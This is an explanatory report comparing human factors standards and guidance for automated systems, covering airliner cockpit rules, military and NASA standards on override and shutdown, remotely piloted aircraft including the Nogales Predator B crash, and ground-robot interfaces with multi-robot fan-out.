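Section 25.1322, on alerts to the crew, is much more specific. Warnings must be red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must get the pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The design must also minimise false and nuisance alerts. The European guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* covers visual, aural and tactile alerts, how to manage them, and how to standardise their colours. Such specific guidance takes precedence where it conflicts with the guidance on 25.1302.

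An alert can also count as a means of managing errors under clause (d), but only if it points to the error. If a pilot accidentally switches off a hydraulic pump, the low-pressure alert looks the same as it would for a pump failure, and the crew may not discover the mistake until they work through the checklist. The equipment cannot detect many errors because, as the FAA points out, it often has no way to determine what the crew intended. The agency counts terrain and collision warnings as a second layer of protection for such cases.

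Volpe's *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017) describes how Volpe compiled the scattered cockpit rules into a guide for the FAA's certification staff. The guide covers ten topics, including error management and automation, and its six appendices include sample checklists and test scenarios. It is not a means of compliance, so a manufacturer who followed all of it would still have to show compliance with each regulation.

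### Outcomes and catalogues

Section 25.1302 states outcomes that the cockpit must achieve, while the HFDS is a catalogue of features and practices. An inspector can check many catalogue rules by looking. The A320 met a rule of this type, which required a clear indication of the active autopilot mode. An outcome rule gives the regulator grounds to reject a panel that has every listed feature but still confuses pilots. It also lets the regulator approve that panel if the evaluation pilots happen to cope with it. The FAA admits that compliance with such requirements is often open to interpretation.

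Rules that specify outcomes also stay relevant for longer. The FAA gives as a reason for the new rule that older rules on which way a control must move did not cover cursors or on-screen menus. The requirement to be "clear and unambiguous" applies to a touch screen or a voice command without amendment. But it gives a designer almost no help in choosing between two layouts, and a catalogue is useful for that.

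In practice each form contains some of the other. The one-page rule comes with a 54-page circular, plus appendices, containing much catalogue-style advice, such as not relying on colour alone to distinguish controls. The HFDS requires predictable behaviour but gives no better measure of it than clause (c) does. The more important difference is probably who has to prove what. An applicant must persuade the authority before it can sell the aircraft, while a supplier under the HFDS only has to meet the requirements that remain after tailoring. An airliner manufacturer cannot negotiate its way out of clause (c) because of cost, although the word "practicable" allows cost to be considered under clause (d).

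### Military equipment

The American military lists its requirements in MIL-STD-1472. The current revision, H, dates from September 2020. An earlier revision, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1996), gives its purpose as mission success and includes safety as one of several qualities, alongside effectiveness, simplicity, efficiency and reliability.

*Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* requires that every input produce a response the user can perceive, and that status information about the system's modes be available at all times, "either automatically or by request as needed". A design that showed the mode only when the operator opened a menu could meet that requirement. But an operator who is wrong about the mode has no reason to open the menu, because he thinks he already knows it. Displaying the current mode at all times is better, and the FAA's circular recommends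 this but does not require it.

The military also has a process standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, which requires a contractor to analyse the mission, assign the right functions to people and equipment, and check that the people's tasks are within human capabilities. The contractor must do this as early as possible, then turn the results into design features. The customer can cite all or part of the standard in a contract to get assurance of "positive management control" of the human engineering effort.

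That assurance covers only the effort, so a contractor could carry out every analysis and still deliver the window that displayed 33. But a process standard does make somebody consider whether to automate a function while the decision is still cheap to change, and an inspection of the finished panel comes too late for that. The FAA issued HF-STD-004, its standard for contractors' human factors work, in 2009, and it serves the same purpose in the agency's own purchases. It also covers subcontractors and requires the human factors work to be part of the overall systems engineering.

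### Spacecraft

NASA (2026) issued the current revision of volume 2 of its Spaceflight Human-System Standard, NASA-STD-3001, on 14 July 2026. The standard covers what the crew depends on, from drinking water to spacesuits, and binds contractors to the extent that their contracts cite it. About five of its 389 pages deal with automated and robotic systems. They contain fourteen requirements that date from 2023, each written as a mandatory "shall" statement with a rationale.

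Four of the requirements concern the information a system must provide. It must show its state, health, configuration and projected future state. It must also notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations, record its performance for the crew and the ground, and indicate whether the person or the machine is supposed to act. NASA justifies the last requirement by citing close calls in which an operator delayed an action.

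The next four requirements concern control. The operator must be able to override the automation and shut it down, change its settings within safe limits, choose from a range of ways to control it, and take over safely when it fails.

Three requirements apply to decision aids. The operator decides when to use an aid, and the aid must explain its recommendations and their consequences and notify the operator when it cannot handle a problem. The HFDS recommends this notification but does not require it. The final three requirements cover cases in which nobody might be in control. A system that crosses its safety threshold must protect itself or prompt the operator to take over, and it must stay safe if the operator does not respond. Only a person may start an autonomous robot or restart it after an emergency stop.

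NASA also writes that crews must be able to recover from emergencies and operate the system manually if the automation fails. This resembles the principle that Volpe's draft for the HFDS apparently dropped. But this broad statement appears in the introduction to the fourteen requirements, so a contract that cited only the numbered requirements could leave out part of it. In the introduction, NASA also equates being in command with the power to override or shut down, which is much less than the active involvement Billings wanted, and exempts cases in which a person has too little time to intervene successfully. Similarly, in its separate human-rating standard, which sets technical requirements for spacecraft that carry people, NASA requires a manual override of higher-level software only when the change to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe.

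The FAA considers it infeasible to set criteria for how often errors may occur in trials, while NASA includes a table of maximum observed rates for errors that the design induces. NASA can set these limits without the validated method that the FAA finds missing, because they apply to errors observed in a trial and do not predict how often crews will make them in flight. Whether a design meets them still depends on how hard the test tasks are.

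The *Human Integration Design Handbook* gives designers background information in the same order as volume 2. NASA describes it as a resource for preparing a project's own requirements, and it is not binding. A companion document explains the methods NASA has used to develop crewed spacecraft.

### Overriding a machine when Earth is minutes away

NASA's rules for displays cover response times of fractions of a second. According to research that NASA cites, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and one within a second does not interrupt the user's train of thought. A radio signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. The fourteen automation requirements give no figure for such a delay, but it changes what designers must do to meet them. For example, NASA suggests that the operator might call the ground when a decision aid faces a problem it can't handle. On Mars, the answer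 could take three-quarters of an hour, so the crew would need more of the expertise on board.

Under NASA's override requirement, V2 10165, automated or robotic systems must give the human operator "the ability to safely override and shut down automated systems or subsystems". NASA reasons that an operator may decide that a system presents a risk, or may need to redirect its work. People must keep ultimate control of the vehicle throughout the mission, and using the override must not inadvertently harm the crew or the vehicle.

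A programme that adopts the requirement also needs a verification, meaning the evidence that will show the system complies. For an invented Mars habitat with a robot arm and automatic air control, it might have three parts:

1. Analysis: engineers list every automated function and how long a fault would take to cause harm. If that is less than 44 minutes, the longest round trip for a signal, the override must be on board.
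2. Demonstration: in a simulator with the link to Earth cut, each of six crew members stops the arm in mid-movement, then runs the air system by hand for an hour.
3. Pass criterion: all six succeed without help, and no override leaves the arm or the cabin air in a dangerous state.

All the numbers except the signal time are made up. "Safely" is the hardest word to verify, because stopping an arm usually removes a hazard, while stopping the air supply creates one.

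The delay also makes it important who counts as the operator. If controllers on Earth do, many faults develop too quickly for them to intervene, and a designer could use the exemption to leave out the override. Since the rationale requires human control throughout the mission, it makes more sense to treat the crew on board as the operator. A habitat that stands empty between visits has no crew to fill that role, so it would have to rely mostly on the requirements for the system to protect itself and stay safe when nobody responds.

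The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Issuer | Object | Form | Legal force | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | FAA | Equipment airliner pilots use | Outcomes | Regulation | 2013 |
| CS 25.1302 | EASA | Equipment airliner pilots use | Outcomes | Binding through certification | 2007 text; changes since proposed |
| 14 CFR 25.1322 | FAA | Cockpit alerts | Specific requirements | Regulation | 2010 |
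| AC 25.1302-1 | FAA | Compliance with 25.1302 | Guidance | Optional method | 2013 |
| Cockpit guide | Volpe, for the FAA | Displays and controls | Compilation | None | 2016 |
| HF-STD-001B (HFDS) | FAA | Air traffic and technical systems | Catalogue | By contract | 2016 |
| HF-STD-004 | FAA | Contractors' human factors work | Process | By contract | 2009 |
| MIL-STD-1472H | Department of Defense | Military equipment | Catalogue | By contract | 2020 |
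| MIL-STD-46855A | Department of Defense | Contractors' human engineering work | Process | By contract | 2011 |
| NASA-STD-3001, vol. 2, rev. F | NASA | Crewed spacecraft, habitats and suits | Catalogue with rationales | By contract or programme document | 2026 |
| *Human Integration Design Handbook* | NASA | Crewed spacecraft, habitats and suits | Handbook | None | 2014 |

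## What guidance exists for remotely piloted aircraft?

Airliner rules and NASA's spaceflight standard mostly assume that the crew is inside the vehicle. The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft flies or supervises it by radio from a control station, which may be a laptop or a trailer full of screens. Much of the civil guidance for these stations comes from Alan Hobbs, a researcher at San José State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, and his colleagues. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a book chapter with accident figures up to 2015, Hobbs found several human factors guides for military systems but no human factors standards for civil systems flying in civilian airspace.

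*Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2021) describes evidence from focus groups, held by 2016, in which 23 remote pilots recalled hazardous events or errors and how someone had resolved them. Researchers had used the method in the 1940s and found that many "pilot errors" reflected poor cockpit design. The remote pilots described 90 incidents, 60 of them with aircraft weighing between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds and only 17 with aircraft under 400 pounds. Volunteers' memories can't show how often a problem occurs, and few of these incidents involved small drones, but the accounts often have enough detail for a designer to see what went wrong.

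### What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

Remote pilots rely almost entirely on displays because they can't feel turbulence, hear hail on the fuselage or smell a fire as a pilot in a cockpit can. One told the researchers that he discovered a stuck throttle only when his aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off, and that he would have felt the problem in a cockpit. The control station therefore has to make changes in the aircraft's state noticeable, which numeric readouts do badly. Another pilot sometimes wrote down the pitch and roll figures to keep track of which way they were changing. Graphics, sounds or vibration might help, but Hobbs wrote that research had yet to identify the most useful cues.

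The radio link adds delay. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the pilot then waits about as long to see the response. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Delays of less than a tenth of a second can affect precise steering, so an aircraft that needed continuous steering would be hard to fly by satellite. It also could not tolerate an interruption in the link. Virtually all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have some automation on board, which the pilot supervises. Wiener and Curry asked whether control should be automated at all, but designers of these aircraft mostly don't have that choice.

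That reliance means the control station has to confirm that a command has arrived, show what the automation is doing with it, and let the pilot change it. In one case, a pilot ordered a holding pattern and the aircraft turned the wrong way. He overrode it and tried again, but it made the same wrong turn before he managed to redirect it. Long, quiet flights also make supervision harder. A 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots and identified the control station environment as a major contributor.

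No radio link is perfectly reliable, so the aircraft also needs instructions for losing it. Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages:

1. The aircraft continues to follow the last command while an on-board timer measures the outage.
2. When the timer runs out, the aircraft starts a stored procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a chosen point.
3. The link returns, and the pilot takes over again. Control inputs made during the outage must not cause a sudden change.

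In the first stage, a brief turn towards a mountain can become permanent if the link fails before the pilot sends the next command. In the second, the stored procedure may be out of date. At a handover, one crew found that their stored procedure would have sent the aircraft through terrain on the way to its next waypoint. Pilots may have to update the procedure as often as every ten minutes, so the control station should show where the aircraft would go if the link failed now, and how soon it would turn. Air traffic controllers need to know this too. They usually talk to the remote pilot through the aircraft's own radio, so a lost link can also cut off the conversation, as it did for one crew who then spent several minutes looking for the controllers' phone number.

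Pilots can also pass control between stations in flight. In one style of transfer, both stations can command the aircraft for a short time, and the crews must not send commands at the same time. In another, the first station gives up control before the second takes it, leaving a gap when nobody can command the aircraft. The FAA stated in 2013 that it would not accept such gaps in future civil operations. Whatever the style, the stations need to show who has control and whether their settings match. During one transfer on the ground, the aircraft jumped its chocks when the first station had the engine idling and the parking brake set, while the second had 80 per cent power and the brake off.

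A remote pilot may have to crash the aircraft on purpose. With nobody aboard, saving the aircraft matters less than protecting people below, so the pilot needs to know what is on the ground. For wildfire flights in 2007, NASA chose more than 280 emergency sites in advance. The control station also has to prevent accidental flight termination, which caused the first loss of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft. In *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs describes an incident in which an operator put a manual down on a keyboard and the pressure on the keys armed the termination command. The operator saw the countdown and cancelled it in time.

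### The crash near Nogales

Several of these problems occurred together near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006, in the first unmanned aircraft accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated (NTSB, 2007). US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B, a turboprop aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, to watch the southern border at night. The control station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control to the other one.

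The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a lever on each console that the manufacturer called a condition lever. The lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
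| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m., and his console froze shortly afterward. The checklist included a step to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. Camera operators usually left one of the second console's levers in the middle, where it locked the camera's iris. When the pilot switched consoles, that lever cut off the engine's fuel.

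According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the station used the same tone for every warning, and when one sounded, a technician thought the satellite link had been lost. The second console's main display did not show engine data, and a lower display mixed those data with other warnings in no order of priority. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He decided to shut off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure and climb to 15,000 feet.

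The aircraft could not climb without engine power. To save its battery, it had shut down its satellite link and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to controllers. The automatic ignition did not work without the satellite link. The aircraft glided below the reach of the ground antenna and crashed within 100 yards of a house, without hurting anyone. The investigators thought the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

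The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor who should have been in the station. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the training on handing over control in the air. The NTSB did not include the lever in its statement of probable cause, but it wrote in its recommendations that a lever with two functions could shut down the engine if a crew did not follow procedure. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the Coast Guard had stopped after a switch between operating positions, and that crew restarted it.

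Cockpit designers have long made controls distinguishable by touch so that pilots do not mistake one for another. A lever that regulates light on one console and fuel on the next violates that principle. It also creates a mode problem, like the knob in the Strasbourg A320, because the same control does different things in different modes.

The remedy proposed after the accident was to block the transfer whenever the two sets of levers did not match. The FAA later listed such interlocks among its accepted means of managing airline pilots' errors. An interlock is a better safeguard than a stricter checklist, since haste is the most likely reason for skipping one. Its design would matter, because a frozen console may not report its own settings reliably. The NTSB could not judge the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details it requested.

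The investigators also criticised the lost-link plan. The aircraft could not land by itself, so it would follow its stored route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. Planners had checked the route using online satellite images, some of which were one to three years old. The NTSB asked for routes that endangered fewer people and ended in a safe place to crash.

### Accident figures

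Hobbs collected accident rates from several periods. The MQ-9 in the table is the Predator B. The figure for general aviation, which is civil flying outside the airlines, comes from Hobbs's slides.

| Date | Remotely piloted aircraft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Some types: 30 to 300 times the rate for general aviation | General aviation |
| 2006–2010 | Customs and Border Protection MQ-9s: 53 accidents per 100,000 flying hours | General aviation: about 7 |
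| Reported in 2013 | US Army: 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours | Army aircraft with pilots aboard: 4.4 |
| 2015 | US Air Force MQ-9s: 4.0 destroyed per 100,000 hours | Air Force aircraft with pilots aboard: 0.41 |

The Air Force comparison, which shows a rate about ten times higher, is the most reliable because a destroyed aircraft is hard to overlook or define differently. The Customs figure is based on relatively few flying hours, and the Army acknowledged that it was missing many of its unmanned aircraft accidents. All the figures are more than ten years old, and the Air Force's rate had improved markedly by 2015. Hobbs attributes the difference partly to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and partly to poor attention to human factors.

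It is unclear how large that last part is. FAA-funded research on control stations has repeated a claim that human factors account for 69 per cent of unmanned aircraft accidents. A blog post, *UAS GCS Human Factors Issues (ASCI 638, 2.6)* (geofftbarnes, 2017), cites a 2016 compilation of accident studies by Marshall, Barnhart, Shappee and Most, in which the share ranges from 32 to 69 per cent. The 69 per cent figure is therefore probably the highest of several results, and it is unclear which study first produced it. The full range is fairer to quote, but "human factors" can cover both a badly placed switch and a poor decision by the pilot, which need different remedies.

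### The NASA guidelines for remote pilot stations

NASA's researchers began by listing the pilot's tasks. They based the list on the FAA's 2013 plan for these aircraft, because designers divide work between person and machine in so many ways that a common list would otherwise seem impossible, as Hobbs and Shively explain in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*. The plan assumed that each aircraft would have a pilot in command, comply with existing rules, and not fly autonomously under normal conditions. It also assumed that the pilot could take control at any time during normal operations. Every station would have to support the tasks that follow from those assumptions. The researchers drew up the list with members of an industry standards committee, and were adding to it from simulations, accident reports and interviews with pilots.

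They then broke each task down. "Monitor and control status of links", for example, includes checking that the station is connected to the right aircraft and staying aware of signal strength. The pilot may therefore need a display of signal strength and a map of where coverage ends. After identifying these needs, the designer considers whether to present signal strength as text, a graphic or a sound, and when to warn of a likely loss of signal.

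The researchers limited the guidelines to tasks where an error could have serious consequences, or where simulations, experience or experts pointed to a problem. For each task, they looked first for an existing regulation, then for a standard for unmanned aircraft, then for a general human factors standard. They wrote a new guideline only if they found none of these.

Hobbs and Beth Lyall, of the company Research Integrations, produced the resulting draft in 2016. Hobbs counts 160 guidelines specific to remotely piloted aircraft. They follow a list of fifteen tasks, grouped under the traditional pilot headings of aviate, navigate and communicate. Four of the tasks have no real equivalent in an ordinary cockpit: managing the links, transferring control, refreshing the lost-link plan, and terminating the flight.

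The scheme has four main categories, plus general human factors principles. The entries below show what the categories might contain for the radio link. The first two come from the worked example, and the last two are guidelines from the set.

| Category | Content |
|---|---|
| What the pilot must do | Stay aware of the link's strength and quality |
| What the station must show | Link strength and the geographical limits of coverage |
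| Which controls it needs | A means of setting how long an outage must last before the lost-link response starts |
| Which properties it must have | A warning sound for a lost control link that has no other meaning |

Another guideline recommends that the crew should have to take two distinct and dissimilar actions to start a flight termination. The guidance also recommends giving the crew visual and audible warnings before the system's final activation, and designing its controls to prevent accidental use. A fourth guideline that Hobbs quotes echoes the Nogales report: "Payload controls should be separate from controls with safety-of-flight functions."

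Hobbs (2014), in *The Development of Human Factor Guidelines for Unmanned Aircraft System Control Stations*, says an effective guideline should apply to many kinds of system, leave designers some freedom, and avoid fixing standards too early for a technology that is still developing. Hobbs and Shively add, among other things, that evidence should support a guideline and that someone should be able to assess whether a design meets it.

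The payload guideline does well on these tests. It applies to a laptop as well as a trailer, leaves the shape and position of the controls open, and is easy to check. Its drawback is that a console that can replace another needs a complete set of flight controls, which sit idle while the operator is using the camera. The timer guideline also passes, but it is not sufficient. One pilot, whose aircraft kept turning for home after brief outages, set the timer to just less than the length of the mission. Another programmed a three-hour delay. The link then failed, and a colleague arriving to take over refused at first to accept an aircraft whose position he did not know. A station that met the guideline would have allowed both delays. The station also needs some limit on the delay, or at least a display that shows the setting to whoever takes over.

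Avoiding early standards also has drawbacks. The pilot of NASA's Ikhana, a version of the Predator B, needed seven steps with a trackball and menus to answer an air traffic controller's routine request to identify the aircraft, which takes one step in a cockpit. At a National Academies workshop, a participant warned against casually changing cockpit display standards, because they "were developed to prevent people from dying". Two speakers replied that the right conventions depend on the task, and that some tasks no longer require flying the way a pilot does.

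An abstract collected in *Human Factors in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* proposes a third source of rules, the American standard for office computer workstations. The study examined 20 unmanned systems and found their workstations up to 98 per cent similar to office ones. The office standard could well improve fonts and seating, but the tasks can still differ when the hardware is similar. Remote pilots also complain about keyboards and pull-down menus. Cockpit practice is usually the better starting point for functions that both kinds of pilot perform, and new rules make most sense for control links, transfers of control and flight termination.

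### What simulations add

Most of the NASA guidelines rest on incidents, existing standards and analysis, but researchers have more directly tested the displays that help a remote pilot stay away from other aircraft. An American standards committee defined "well clear" as staying at least 4,000 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with a further limit of roughly 35 seconds to the closest approach. An informative display shows only the traffic, a suggestive display adds a range of possible manoeuvres, and a directive display gives the pilot a single manoeuvre.

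Hobbs reports simulations in which Rorie, Fern and Shively (2016) compared displays that gave only traffic information with suggestive displays. With suggestive displays, pilots began to manoeuvre sooner, made smaller manoeuvres, and lost separation less often and less severely. This is good evidence for adding suggestions to traffic information. Directive displays produced even faster responses, but that does not show whether pilots would notice a wrong instruction. Certifying directive displays would also be too demanding for a minimum requirement.

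The limit for voice delay is less settled. FAA policy requires an average one-way delay of less than 250 milliseconds between pilot and controller, and several studies found delays of up to 350 milliseconds tolerable in controllers' transmissions. In a 2015 simulation, remote pilots talked over other people about as often with a 1.5-second delay as with a 5-second delay. Hobbs concluded that researchers had not yet found the longest tolerable delay.

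The FAA also funded recommendations from ASSURE, a research alliance on unmanned aircraft safety. ASSURE (2021) covered fixed-wing aircraft over 55 pounds that fly beyond the pilot's sight. It reviewed studies of control stations, accidents and federal regulations, then recommended minimum requirements for how the pilot and automation divide the work and what information the pilot needs. These minimums are for safe operation, so a station could meet them and still be tiring or awkward to use.

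ASSURE's *A10* project added four minimum procedures for pilots and 46 for operations, covering single-engine aircraft with one pilot. The researchers checked them in simulated control stations. Such trials can show that a crew can carry out a procedure, but they are weaker evidence that a hurried crew will. The Nogales crew, for example, already had a suitable checklist and did not follow it.

### NATO and ICAO

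STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard intended to let one country's control station operate another's aircraft. It standardises the messages between them and defines levels of control, from receiving sensor data to full control including launch and recovery. A station with compatible messages can still be hard to use, and NATO published separate human factors guidance in 2007 and 2009. Roos (2014), writing for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, set out to find further hazards by working through the remote pilot's procedures in each phase of a NATO flight in shared airspace.

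The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards for its member states, expects a licensed remote pilot to provide "real-time piloting control". *Introduction to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* quotes this phrase from Annex 2, ICAO's rules of the air. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) listed human factors issues for ICAO's expert panel, from licensing to maintenance during flight. They assumed that a person would command each system, and left out fully autonomous flight and one person controlling several aircraft.

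### Part 108 and taking over by hand

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. People would give the aircraft simplified commands instead of flying it by hand. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft in flight. The proposal is not binding, and the FAA can change these provisions in the final rule. ASTM's *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, a planned industry standard, would set minimum requirements for stations from which crews supervise automated aircraft beyond their sight.

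Simplified commands are compatible with the FAA's 2013 assumption if "assume control" means being able to change what the aircraft does next, but not if it means flying by hand. The delay on a satellite link had already made flying by hand impractical for many aircraft. ICAO's wording is harder to satisfy, because someone who approves a route and watches its progress is hardly providing real-time piloting control. The pilot cannot exercise control under any version of the principle while the link is lost, so Hobbs expected that future collision avoidance systems would have to act without the pilot.

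Removing hand controls also removes some opportunities for error. The Nogales accident could not have happened in the same way at a station with no fuel lever. But the pilot whose aircraft turned the wrong way in its holding pattern recovered because he could override the automation and send the aircraft somewhere else. A supervisor therefore needs at least one command that still works when the automation's plan is wrong, such as a heading and an altitude. If the only commands were "return" and "land", the supervisor could not correct a return route that led into a hillside.

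## What guidance exists for ground robots and for one person controlling several vehicles?

Makers of military ground robots have no regulation to meet that is comparable to 25.1302, which an airliner manufacturer must satisfy before it can sell an aircraft. An army can cite MIL-STD-1472 in the contract, and much of that standard will apply to the robot's screen and buttons. But guidance on how a soldier should steer a robot he can't see, or keep track of eight robots, comes mostly from non-binding literature reviews and technical reports.

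This shortage of guidance is long-standing. An Army Science Board panel looking ahead to 2015–2020 found no systematic study of human-robot interface design. It also found a disconnect between the robots' users and developers. The workshop behind the National Academies' *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) aimed partly to sort out what researchers knew and what they still needed to know before anyone could write guidelines. *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) still found a lack of practical guidance. Of the 38 studies it reviewed, 22 concerned aircraft and only five ground vehicles.

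### Steering through a camera

*Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, covers the problems robot operators face. A ground robot's camera sits low and shows a narrow part of the scene, which makes distances hard to judge. At the World Trade Center in 2001, one robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not tell why from the video. A wider view helps with turning and with navigating unfamiliar terrain, but it also reduces detail, makes the robot seem to move faster and can cause motion sickness. The review therefore leaves designers to balance these effects and does not recommend a viewing angle.

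Chen and colleagues also summarise seven interface principles that Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen published in 2003:

1. Switching between ways of controlling the robot should take little time and effort.
2. Commands should be natural where possible, such as a route sketched on a map.
3. The operator should act on the robot's surroundings directly, for example by touching the place in the picture where the robot should go.
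4. Where that is impossible, the display should keep the operator's attention on the surroundings and not on the robot.
5. The operator should be able to change a value where the display shows it, so that an altitude reading also sets the altitude.
6. The display should hold what the operator would otherwise have to remember, such as nearby terrain outside the sensors' view.
7. The interface should direct attention to critical information at the right time.

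The fourth principle differs most from aviation guidance, which mostly concerns showing the state of the machine. It suits a robot that is working properly, but the operator whose robot was stuck on the rod needed information about the robot itself. A display designed strictly around the rubble would not have helped him much.

### The Army's thirteen guidelines

*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) draws thirteen guidelines from four Army research programmes. Those on speech control are specific enough to apply directly. Speech is quicker when the soldier has a second task or needs an item buried in a menu, while manual control is better for continuous movements such as turning. Soldiers had trouble panning and tilting a robot's arm by voice because each spoken command produced a separate movement. The guideline on bomb disposal,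 which favours stereo displays and controllers that give the hand some feeling of contact, is supported by less evidence. The study had nine participants, and the controller's effect on speed was not statistically significant.

Two experiments at the University of Central Florida examined whether the operator or the automation should make decisions. In the first, operators supervised robots in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. The operator or the automation had to spot a possible hazard and stop the robot, identify the object, and choose an action under the rules of engagement. On the first of these tasks, operators working manually were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the automation. People were useful for identifying objects, but choosing the action was best left to the automation, and operators who overrode it could make the outcome worse.

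The second experiment simulated pedestrians crossing a robot's path. The automation chose the correct action either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. It either acted alone, stopped the robot and waited for the operator's consent (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), or acted unless the operator overrode it (level 6). Level 6, which researchers call management by exception, produced the safest decisions overall. Operators at that level corrected the less reliable automation and mostly left the more reliable automation alone. At level 5, operators were more inclined to second-guess the automation when it was right.

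This result is hard to reconcile with the HFDS's advice to limit automation to suggestions when the risk is high, since a pedestrian in front of a robot is surely a high-risk case. The experiment is good evidence that asking for consent is not always safer, but weaker evidence that management by exception would be safe in the field. The researchers had written the rules of engagement themselves, so every situation had a known right answer, and a soldier under fire may be too busy to object in time.

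Barnes and colleagues still require the operator to have final decision authority, and they accept management by exception as meeting this requirement. They also require the machine to signal its intentions clearly, as Billings did for cockpits.

Another guideline came from tests of RoboLeader, a software agent that watches a group of robots, proposes new routes and carries them out when the operator agrees. In these tests, missed problems did more damage than false alarms, whereas earlier research had suggested that false alarms were worse because operators stop believing the alarms. Operators could check a false alarm with a glance at the map, but if the agent tended to miss problems, they had to keep watching the map and scanned less well for targets. Barnes and colleagues therefore accept an agent that leans towards false alarms, provided that the false alarms are few and easy to check.

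### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Goodrich and Olsen's work also gives a rough way to estimate how many robots one person can control, which they called fan-out. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can perform acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore its performance.

Suppose the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 20. Each robot then needs the operator for 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter of his time, so he can handle four. Put another way, while the first robot runs alone for 60 seconds, he can attend to three others for 20 seconds each. In general:

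Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Now suppose the operator also spends 10 seconds on each visit waiting for the robot's picture to load and remembering what it was doing. If he can do nothing else in that time, each visit takes 30 seconds and he can control three robots (60/30 + 1), one fewer than he could without the delay. This is a good argument for Goodrich and Olsen's sixth principle.

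Waiting in a queue is different, because the robot loses time but the operator doesn't. With five robots and no loading delay, the operator gets back to each one every 100 seconds. In that time, each robot gets 20 seconds of attention, does 60 seconds of useful work alone, and performs below standard for the remaining 20. That may be fine for robots mapping an empty building. Fan-out is the largest number of robots the operator can keep working properly all the time, and some missions don't need that.

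The estimate assumes that the robots are identical and need help one at a time, and that the operator has no other work and always knows which robot to attend to. It also depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so six seconds of neglect and two of interaction would also give four robots, although few people could switch between robots every two seconds for long.

Neglect time is also random, so a version of the principles republished by Design Principles FTW (2021) advises users to plan for the worst case. If a robot that usually manages 60 seconds alone sometimes manages only 20, the safe number of robots falls from four to two. An undo function would let the operator plan for the average instead, because he could reverse some of the damage from arriving late.

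The field evidence fits the idea behind the formula but does not test the formula itself. In an Army demonstration that Chen and colleagues describe, one soldier could realistically control several ground vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. The formula would predict this if an attack cut the neglect time to almost nothing. In the first RoboLeader experiment, operators rerouted up to eight robots around obstacles faster with the agent than by hand. Neither account gives the neglect and interaction times, so we cannot tell whether the formula would have predicted the right number of vehicles.

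*Human – Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) covers 53 publications and was written for Canada's defence department. It found that adding vehicles generally increases the operator's workload and reduces situation awareness, but has an inconsistent effect on performance. The formula does not account for situation awareness, so an operator could keep four robots moving and have little idea what any of them had found. At the time of the review, most military unmanned vehicles still needed several people each.

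The Canadian review's recommendations are more for researchers than for designers. It identifies the number of vehicles, the automation and the interface as the three main influences on performance, and recommends studying them together because they interact. Automation and interfaces that adapt to the operator and the mission seemed promising to the reviewers, but they wanted more experiments before these were used in military operations. The HFDS rules on adaptive automation went further than the reviewers thought the research allowed. The reviewers also wanted teams to be tested with real vehicles in simulated missions.

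The formula is most useful to designers for ruling out plans. If measured times give a fan-out of three, a plan for one soldier to run eight robots would need more capable robots or shorter interactions. Even a fan-out of eight would not be enough on its own to justify that plan.

### Issues without answers

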